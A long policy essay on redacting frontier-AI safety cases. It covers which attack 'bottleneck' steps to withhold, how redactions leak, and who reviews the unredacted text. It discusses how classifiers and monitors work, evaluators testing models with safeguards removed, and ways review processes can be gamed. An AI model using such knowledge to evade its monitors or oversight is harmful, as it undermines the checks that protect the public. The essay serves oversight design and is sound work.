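Some of these choices are no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to publish safety documents and allow redactions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, does the same for its signatories. The table describes the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

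| | What a developer may remove | What it must explain | What it must keep | Who can see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | What it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | The unredacted information, for five years | No automatic recipient; the state receives summaries of some risk assessments |
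| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | What it must remove to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to obey the law | No specific duty | The unredacted safety protocol, for as long as the model is in use plus five years | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, with cuts only where federal law requires them |
| EU Code of Practice | Anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | No specific duty | Its documentation, for at least ten years | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

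All three would let a developer keep a list of bottleneck steps out of public view. California's law allows redactions to protect public safety, as did New York's original text. The European code instead refers to removals that protect safeguards, and an attack step is not a safeguard. But the code requires only a summary with high-level descriptions, which need not include the steps. California likewise requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer there may also have nothing to redact.

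The rules differ mainly in who can check the cuts. California requires an explanation but does not automatically send the full text to anyone. The original New York text required no explanation but let officials demand the document. The European code sends the fullest version to a regulator without waiting for a request. The European approach is the most useful for a bottleneck argument, because a general explanation such as "removed for public safety" would be equally true of a sound list of steps and a careless one. But the regulator must also be secure, because it will hold lists from several companies.

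Because California requires developers to keep the unredacted text, investigators can compare it with what the developer told the public if a later model or incident casts doubt on an inability argument. The five-year retention period may be too short for this. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full version, to show later that nobody had changed it.

### How redactions reveal what they cover

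Suppose the public version describes how hard each of the five steps is, and the developer blacks out only the paragraph on step C. Every reader now knows which step to look at. The developer could instead black out the difficulty paragraph for all five steps, or leave the topic out. Readers would lose four harmless paragraphs, but they could no longer single out step C by what is missing.

The length of a gap can also help an attacker identify what was removed. Suppose the attacker has four candidates for a missing name, with 9, 13, 21 and 30 letters. If the black bar has room for about 21 letters, only one fits. The developer can prevent this by replacing every cut with the same short marker, so that a missing word looks the same as a missing page. It should also produce the public file from new text instead of covering passages in the original. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort,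 Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over some passages, and journalists recovered the words by copying the text underneath.

Labelling each redaction with its reason creates a conflict between safety and accountability. If the developer marks one gap "public safety" and another "trade secret", attackers know which gap is worth filling. Using the same label for both would hide this from attackers, but the public could not see whether the company is using safety as an excuse to protect its business. The developer could use a neutral marker in the text and publish the totals for each reason at the front, for instance 14 redactions for public safety and 6 for commercial reasons. This would still satisfy a promise to disclose every redaction and justify it in general terms.

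Readers can also learn about redacted material by comparing versions. In May 2025, Anthropic listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from its models. The February 2026 list repeats the first six, then has an item marked only "redacted", followed by the old seventh. Readers can infer that Anthropic added a route between the two reports and considered it too dangerous to describe, but they can't infer what the route is. In a list of attack steps, however, a similar insertion could show where the developer had found a new bottleneck. The developer can avoid this by randomly reordering the items each time and publishing only how many there are.

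Even an honest record of changes can have this effect. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research, and included an appendix that helps readers see what changed and why. But if a public safety case concerned bottlenecks, an attacker would look first at a list of its changes, so the developer needs to check that list as carefully as the case itself.

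Long documents are also easy to edit inconsistently. An editor may remove the name of a step from the main text but miss it in a footnote, a chart label or the title of a cited paper. In a harmless example, the February report's table of contents skips from subsection 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9 without comment, while the body marks the missing subsection. For a safety case with five steps and several authors, a developer should search every file, including its hidden data, for each withheld name and its synonyms.

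The people who made the cuts already know what is missing, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the cuts worked. A developer could instead recruit 40 people who fit the actor profile and ask them to guess the hardest step. Half would use only open sources, and the other half would also read the public version and all earlier ones. If 10 of the 20 in the first group chose C and 17 in the second did, the public version probably reveals C. Groups of this size would miss a small leak, so a result of 10 against 12 would not prove the document safe.

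### The Progressive and the government's objections

A developer can also give information away by objecting to what someone else publishes. In 1979 the United States government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the account together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about nuclear weapon design could be secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone who had never seen a classified document.

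The magazine refused to withdraw the article, and the government went to court in *United States v. The Progressive*. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publication. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide.

To win the injunction, the government had to persuade the judge that the article was dangerous, which it was only if Morland, an amateur whose theory had not been confirmed, was largely right. In April, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that statements the government filed had in effect confirmed the design, which they believed nobody could have done from unclassified material alone. In September, another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, that covered much of the same ground. The government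 dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

A developer's response to an outsider's guess about the bottleneck can reveal whether the guess is right. Suppose readers think a guess has a 30% chance of being right, and that the developer would object to 90% of correct guesses and 10% of wrong ones. If the developer objects, the chance that the guess is right rises to 79%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 5%. Silence is therefore informative too, unless the developer treats every guess the same way. For example, if it never comments on any guess, the chance stays at 30%.

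Such a policy is hard to keep. A developer that sees an accurate list of steps on a popular website may feel obliged to ask for its removal, but a public request would confirm that the list is accurate. It could instead ask privately, or go through a body that also requests the removal of material that is dangerous for other reasons. Feedback on an outside expert's paper can also reveal the answer. If the developer's staff mark only the passage on C, the expert learns which passage is right. They would do better to give general advice about all five steps, unless the expert has already agreed to keep the answer secret.

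### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over bird flu in 2011 and 2012 tested whether scientists could publish a redacted paper and give the full version only to qualified people. Two groups had studied how the H5N1 virus might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The work could help health agencies recognise a dangerous change in the virus, but it could also help someone produce one.

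The American government, which had helped to fund the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine both papers. Bruce Alberts had suggested in 2005 that the same board study the milk paper. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but withhold the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the government did not order the journals to comply.

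Alberts was by then the editor of *Science*. The journal took the advice seriously, but its response depended on whether the government would produce a clear plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Nobody had such a plan, and someone would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants in many countries and make them keep the secret. Public health laboratories in places where the virus was circulating had a strong claim to the details, but many were outside the United States, and export controls restricted what the government could send abroad. Freedom of information laws also made it hard to guarantee that documents in the government's files would stay secret.

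In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They saw no practical way to set up restricted access in the time available. At the end of March, the American board reconsidered the papers in revised form and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence for the manuscript.

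The board's reversal is weak evidence that withholding the methods was a mistake in principle, but much stronger evidence that a redacted version is hard to defend when the people who need the full one cannot get it. People who favour openness can point out that the board changed its mind once it had better information. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, and officials had told the board more about their value for monitoring the virus. But six members still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, and the board had no middle option because there was no system for restricted access.

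The Forum's middle tier depends on the kind of network that was missing in 2012. An AI developer has fewer people to reach, because an inability argument needs only a handful of competent reviewers, whereas flu laboratories around the world could have used the withheld methods. But those reviewers may work in different countries under different secrecy laws. Before it writes down the steps, the developer should settle who qualifies as a reviewer, where they will read the full version and which export rules apply. If it waits until the public version is due, it may have to choose between publishing the steps and asking everyone to trust a document that no qualified outsider has read.

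## Review of the full case by government evaluators

Government officials with security clearance are obvious candidates to read the unredacted safety case. In a cleared review, they check the case and usually test the model themselves. They can also compare the developer's list of steps with their government's classified information about real attackers. But they may tell the developer only some of their conclusions, and may tell the public nothing.

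### What cleared reviewers can add

Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories may know of people who tried to build weapons and how far they got, which can help correct a developer's estimates. In the invented five-step attack, the developer put an untrained attacker's chance of completing Step C at 5%. Suppose secret records show that similar attackers got past C 40% of the time by finding a way around it. Their chance of completing the whole attack with ordinary tools is then 10.1% rather than 1.26%. The "broad" model, which helps at A, B and D, raises it to 16.2%, above the 10% limit given in the developer's full version. The model may also help with the way around C, which the developer never tested.

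Cleared reviewers can also ask the model questions based on classified threat models. The law may bar a company from holding the details behind such questions, but officials can run the model on a government computer and keep the questions and answers there.

Government evaluators can also tell a developer that its list of bottlenecks is wrong without saying why. Even a bare instruction such as "test Step E again" is a clue, but evaluators can make the clue less informative by asking for new tests at three steps when only one worries them. The developer then runs two unnecessary sets of tests, and its staff have a one in three chance of guessing which step worries the evaluators.

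Secret knowledge can still be wrong, partly because agencies know most about attackers who were caught or watched, and these may differ from the ones who stayed hidden. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. They relied heavily on an informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made his story up. Few people could see how much the judgement depended on him, which limited who could object.

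### How a government review works

The main American evaluator is a small unit of the standards agency NIST. For most of 2026, the unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes much of the process.

A review starts with an access agreement. CAISI's agreements let it evaluate models before and after release and support testing in classified environments. For a bottleneck argument, the agreement should also cover the safety case itself, specifying which officials may read the list of steps and whether their notes on it become classified. If the notes are classified, the developer's uncleared staff could not read comments on a document they wrote.

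The developer then hands over the model in a secure setting. Rules the White House drew up in August reportedly require high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. For a safety case, the equivalent would be a reading room with a record of each visitor, since a visitor could memorize a list of five steps far more easily than a model.

In the third stage, officials test the model. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators need such versions to test an inability argument. Experts from across government may take part, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

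The reviewers next report to the developer in private. They can choose how much to reveal, as in these four invented forms of feedback:

| What reviewers tell the developer | What the developer can do with it | What its staff could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The argument fails | Withdraw the claim or rebuild the whole case | Almost nothing about which step is wrong |
| Repeat the tests at B, C and E | Run the tests and revise the scores | That at least one of the three probably matters |
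| A set of unclassified warning signs | Build new tests or filters | Whatever the government chose to include |
| The full reasons, for a few cleared employees | Correct the list | Everything, but only those employees know it and they cannot explain it to colleagues |

Any public statement comes last. To be useful, it should include the model version, whether the safeguards were off, whether reviewers read the full safety case, and their verdict, none of which identifies an attack step.

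### A classifier built from classified knowledge

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has turned classified knowledge into a tool that a company can use. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and government nuclear experts had developed an AI classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

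According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

Testing it was harder, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

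In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons, since all the errors were missed weapons prompts. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

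That uncertainty matters in real use because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 nuclear conversations concern weapons. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 3.6% would flag about 360 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 of the dangerous ones. Anthropic found false alarms once it began monitoring a share of real traffic, notably when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system that summarises several flagged conversations together classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

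Outsiders cannot check the list of signs and rely on the NNSA's assurance that the labels were right. Still, the project is good evidence that officials can let others use a secret without publishing it. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way.

Knowledge of a bottleneck is harder to convert into a tool. The nuclear list only has to separate discussion of weapons from other discussion, which doesn't require ranking the steps toward a weapon. A developer making an inability argument needs to know whether it has tested the right step, and anyone using a tool to check this would learn which step is the bottleneck.

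Officials could prepare harmless tasks for all five lettered steps, with the same number for each. The developer would run them and return every score, and officials would apply a secret rule that gives the most weight to step C. The developer would learn whether the model passed, but not which score decided the verdict. Officials should give only one verdict per model, because a developer that could submit altered scores and see the verdict change would soon work out the rule.

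### The American evaluator in 2026

At the start of the year, CAISI was the only American body that both tested unreleased models for national security risks and published some of its findings. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department and the White House did not immediately answer questions about it.

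*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times in June, gave an explanation from anonymous sources. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order. After President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented it. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. The sources did not say the halt was meant to protect any particular finding. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing.

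The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to require a licence or permission for release.

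The order's benchmarks concern cyberattacks, so a developer with an inability argument about biological weapons would still depend on whatever testing it agreed with CAISI. The 30-day limit is also tight for claims about people. Hong and colleagues' trial kept novices in the laboratory for eight weeks, so reviewers could check a similar trial but not repeat it.

Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The framework also limits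 employees' access to models during the review.

By September, reviews under the framework had apparently begun. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public learned of this review because Altman chose to mention it, but was not told what the reviewers found.

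CAISI grew weaker over the same months. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. His successor left after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. It was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

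The latest news is about how companies will check themselves. On 3 December administration officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. It gives no date for publishing the framework or resuming the centre's reports. The White House also repeated its assessment that recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but readers cannot tell whether officials found no threat or only a limited one.

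### British and Canadian practice

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times CAISI's budget. It also tests models before release and keeps many details secret, but it has published results in ways that reveal little about its methods. In May 2024, for example, it reported on five leading models, identifying them only by colours such as Red and Blue. It said that several had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Readers could learn what leading models could do without seeing the questions or knowing which company's model did best.

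Hiding the developer's name in a bottleneck argument withholds the wrong information, because the public needs to know which model the claim covers and the sensitive details are about the attack. The British institute's later reports with its American counterpart, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, named the models. The institute has said since its founding that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", so a developer cannot fairly cite a British test as approval, although it can report that the test took place.

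Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives more explicit advice on what to publish. It recommends as much openness as possible, with three tiers of readers much like the Frontier Model Forum's. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, techniques for getting round safeguards, and enough of each test set to keep it out of models' training data. If a test set is dangerous, they should instead publish how they created and validated it, perhaps with artificial examples. They should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

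Threat models are not on the list of things to withhold, so an evaluator who followed the list literally might publish the bottleneck. The advice is to give precise detail on what each test measures and why the evaluator chose it. If five tests covered the five steps of an attack, that detail would describe the attack. But the advice is also to analyse what readers could infer from anything shared, at least for tests of misuse. An evaluator who applied that rule to the threat model would describe the tests together and withhold what each one measures.

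The Canadian paper also recommends a template for evaluation reports and links to one from CAISI, which has stopped publishing its own reports. It treats publishing methods as ordinary scientific practice, even where some content must stay secret. American practice has moved toward secrecy since June, and the public cannot see even the rules for a review.

### How much of the review has to be secret

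There are good reasons to keep some of a cleared review secret. The list of bottlenecks is an attention hazard, and intelligence about attackers may reveal who supplied it. Reed gave another reason in a Semafor column about the White House framework, arguing that the government mainly gains early knowledge of what new models can do, which may be valuable for both attack and defence in cyberspace and which it would want to keep private. He also thought there was little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. But he accepted that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, and noted that there are no secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars.

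Many critics accept some secrecy too. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from 28 groups, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) says there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but the groups want its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. That month, Semafor reported that another group, Protect Democracy, had sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

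*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how officials could publish the rules for reviewing AI while keeping their assessment methods classified. The US government has done this with export rules for decades. It published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to it without knowing how officials broke codes. For AI, De Mooy would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, the time limits and yearly totals of outcomes.

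Her approach works for a bottleneck argument if the published limit covers the whole attack. A government could announce that a model must not multiply an untrained attacker's chance of success by more than 8, and keep the steps and tests classified. Publishing a limit for each step would be riskier, because a stricter limit for step C would identify it as a bottleneck.

The critics have the better case on the White House framework. Officials could disclose how long a review lasts, what verdicts are possible and how to appeal without exposing a list of attack steps. They may have other reasons for secrecy, but they have not published them.

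### Verdicts without reasons

Even if the rules are public, keeping the steps secret may prevent a developer that fails a cleared review from finding out why. De Mooy points out that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand. She wants developers to get a written explanation with only narrow redactions and a right to appeal to another authority. Participation is voluntary, but government pressure can still affect developers. She notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days during the summer.

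The developer needs to support the claim in its safety case that no step is missing. After a favourable verdict, it may want to write that cleared reviewers found no missing steps. But it does not know how thoroughly they searched, or whether their records covered attackers like those in its actor profile. If it relies on their word alone, part of its safety case rests on evidence that neither the developer nor the case's readers have seen.

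The developer can reduce this dependence by asking the reviewers for non-secret facts about their work, such as how many specialists read the list, whether they considered each actor profile separately, and whether they compared the list with classified information or only with their own experience. The developer should also keep its own evidence for every claim, so that the case still holds if the government later withdraws its support. If reviewers object without giving reasons, the developer should still record the objection as a defeater.

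### When the public hears nothing

The process under the June order gives reviewers no power to stop a release, and nobody has to report their objections. If a company says that it gave its model to the government and then releases the model, many people will still assume that the reviewers were satisfied.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little a release proves. Suppose one in five safety cases has a serious flaw, and reviewers find 80% of these flaws and never object to a sound case. Suppose also that developers release the model anyway in half the cases where reviewers object.

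| What the public knows | Chance that the released model's case is seriously flawed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any review | 20% |
| Reviewers examined the case, but nobody published the verdict | 13% |
| Reviewers examined the case and had no objection | 5% |

The first row assumes that no review took place. If half of all models go through a review and the public cannot tell which, the figure for a released model is about 17%. A published verdict therefore accounts for most of the change in the figure, even though it contains no evidence about the attack.

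Announcing that a model "completed" a review is no more informative than announcing nothing, since the model could have failed. Reviewers could avoid this ambiguity by publishing one of a few fixed verdicts for every model, favourable or not.

### Reviewers who lack staff, independence or access

Reviewers with clearances may also lack the expertise or staff to do the work. Finding a missing step in a biological attack takes different specialists from finding one in a cyberattack, and CAISSI has to cover both fields and others on $10 million a year. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues, in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government review. He is right about the clearances, but a government unit with few staff and no permanent leader also lacks capacity.

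The centre's independence is harder to judge. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or play down findings in deference to the industry. Others thought the ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but no findings have been published that could be compared with what the evaluators wrote.

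The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's role because the agency's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and no technically qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under long-term government contracts, assess the models first. Their staff already handle secure work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. A second assessor would take extra time and resources, but it could check a bottleneck list without wider release. It would not be fully independent, because the centres depend on the agencies whose standards they would assess.

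Lawmakers have proposed larger changes. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced another bill on 10 November that would make NSA reviews compulsory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would have to hand over information about their safety tests and generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release. Reviews could last 30 days and be extended by another 30. The second bill would give reviewers the authority they now lack, but it would also give more power to the NSA, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks nobody can check.

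Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have promised more oversight of AI companies. Congressional committees can question officials in closed session, so they could examine a secret review without publishing the attack steps. New York has started its own testing programme, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot check a list of steps that a developer has withheld.

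Foreign governments have the least access, although people in their countries can use the same models. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" with early access. A French or Japanese official who hears that American reviewers had no objection cannot ask which attackers they considered. The EU's AI Office may receive a fuller safety document from the developer, but that document would not include the American government's classified evidence.

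Two governments could each test the same AI model against their own classified threat models and publish only their verdicts. Agreement would be stronger evidence than either verdict alone, if the governments had not relied on the same intelligence. British assessments of Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war agreed with the American ones partly because both drew on Curveball, an Iraqi informant who had fabricated his claims.

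## Review of the full case by independent experts

Experts outside government rarely see classified records of real attackers, but they are freer to publish their conclusions. A developer can let university biologists or a specialist non-profit read the unredacted safety case under a confidentiality agreement, and these reviewers can then tell the public whether its argument holds. Their statement has to be specific enough to inform readers without identifying any step of the attack.

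### The attestation rule in the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and lists 28 things a developer should report. A developer may omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it confirms in its report that it showed that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The report must also include an attestation, in which that party publicly confirms that it has seen the withheld material and states what it concluded.

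Developers who make a bottleneck argument need this rule because the ordinary requirements would expose the steps. For full marks, a developer has to state which threat model and capability each test concerns and why the test suits them. Doing this for five tests of five steps would publish the whole list. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of hazardous information include detailed instructions for critical parts of an attack, but not the mere fact that a part is critical. However, the rule allows an attestation wherever a developer reasonably believes that disclosure would be against the public interest, so it can also cover an attention hazard.

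The rule calls for an attestation "relevant to this information". An institute might satisfy it by writing only that it had received the threat model, without commenting on the model's quality. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to judge only how well a developer reports its tests. A report on badly flawed tests can meet it, because readers get enough detail to notice the flaws. Once the developer withholds that detail, only the independent party can notice them, so its statement has to include a judgement of quality.

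The standard's example of a redacted test question also needs adapting. It states how many steps were removed from the sample answer and roughly how long they were, which helps readers judge how demanding the question was. If a developer gave the approximate length of each redacted step in a bottleneck argument, the longest one might reveal which step is hardest.

### What an adequate attestation would say

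The table shows a draft attestation for the invented five-step attack. The developer claims that the "broad" model multiplies an untrained attacker's chance of success by at most 8, and the reviewers partly disagree.

| What readers need to know | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the case | Two specialists in the relevant science and one AI evaluator, for a fixed fee. One specialist had written some of the test questions and did not review them. |
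| What they read | The full safety case for the broad model, in the version whose hash appears below. |
| Whether the list of steps is complete | Each specialist listed the steps and alternative routes before reading the developer's list. The developer's list has a gap that it has not yet tested. |
| Whether the tests match the steps | We compared every task with its step, using the same criteria. All five tasks met them. |
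| What the developer withheld from the reviewers | One classified source, which the law bars the developer from sharing. |
| Where the reviewers disagree | The evidence supports a limit of about 21, rather than 8. |

The gap is the bypass around Step C considered earlier, which works 2% of the time with ordinary tools and 30% of the time with the model. With ordinary tools, the attacker gets past C by one route or the other 6.9% of the time, and completes the whole attack 1.74% of the time. With the model, the developer's tests allow a success rate of up to 10% at C itself, so the attacker gets past C at most 37% of the time:

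1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 0.37.

Even if the model made every other step certain, the attack could not succeed more often than that. Dividing 37 by 1.74 gives about 21.

Readers learn that the developer's limit is far too low, which matters for the release decision. Attackers learn that the developer overlooked something, but not at which step. That still gives them a reason to search, so the reviewers could give the developer a few weeks to test the gap before publishing their attestation. If the developer corrects its case in that time, the attestation should still record that the reviewers found a gap, because the number of corrections is evidence of how carefully the developer worked.

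Completeness is the hardest of these claims to support. A reviewer who reads the developer's list first will tend to think along the same lines, so the specialists in the draft write their own lists before reading it. Comparing the specialists' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many routes they both missed. Suppose one specialist finds eight routes through the attack, the other finds six, and four routes appear on both lists. The second specialist found half of the first one's routes. If the second specialist's six routes are also about half of all routes, there are about 12 in total. Together the two specialists found 10, so they probably missed about two.

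Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but specialists with the same training probably overlook the same routes, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The attestation should therefore describe how the specialists' backgrounds differ, without revealing which skills the attack needs.

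The reviewers can check the match between tests and steps with a similar exercise. A specialist who has not seen the developer's labels receives the five harmless tasks in random order and tries to assign each one to a step. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 120 attempts on average. A fully correct answer is good evidence that the tasks cover the right subjects, though a task can closely resemble step C and still be much easier. To judge difficulty, the reviewers need results from people who have attempted the tasks.

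Reviewers can report that material was withheld only if they know about it. They should ask the developer to sign a list of the kinds of material it withheld, and publish that list in general terms. An investigator could use the hash of the version they read to check, years later, whether the full case the developer produces is the one it showed the reviewers.

A developer could still ask several reviewers in private and publish only the most favorable review. If each reviewer has an even chance of missing a serious flaw, at least one of three will miss it 87.5% of the time. The developer should therefore name its reviewers before they start and agree that each will publish a statement, whatever they conclude.

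### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has published rules for how outsiders should review its risk reports. It calls the practice an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Reviewers must have significant experience of evaluating AI models for dangerous capabilities, and knowing how such tests can mislead is particularly important. They also need incentives to be candid, which rules out teams that rely wholly on work from Anthropic and its competitors for their income and standing. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve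 it.

Anthropic sends the report to its chosen reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on any release plans before the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but the review would still come after the executives' decision. The reviewers can embarrass the company or persuade it to change course, but they have no power to delay a release themselves.

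Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only to obey the law or to protect its legal rights, and it says that sensitivity or the risk of a leak is not a sufficient reason. If the risk report contained a list of bottleneck steps, the reviewers would therefore normally see it. But the rule applies to what is in the report, and the threat model in Anthropic's February report had no marked cuts and no list of steps. Reviewers of a similar report would first have to ask whether a list exists. They could comment on its absence from the report, since their tasks include assessing whether the report contains enough information to judge the risk.

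Anthropic may also divide a report between reviewers by expertise, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. This limits how many people know the whole case. But if a biologist reads only the threat model and an AI evaluator reads only the test results, nobody checks whether the tests match the attack steps, so at least one person has to read both.

The reviewers must also answer four questions about the public version's redactions, without revealing what the redactions cover:

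- **Scope:** What kinds of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** Do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave?
- **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** Does any redaction bear on a point where the reviewers disagree with the report?

Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, from the February report. A reviewer could have told readers what kind of subject the appendix covered and whether it concerned weapons. A reviewer could also reveal when a developer has labeled a commercial secret as a matter of public safety.

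The question about materiality is the most useful for a bottleneck argument and the most likely to leak information. If reviewers write that their main disagreement concerns the seventh redaction, and readers can see that this redaction is in a paragraph about one lettered step, the answer reveals which step the reviewers disagree about. The reviewers could instead answer for the whole threat model, for example by writing that at least one of its redactions is material to their disagreement.

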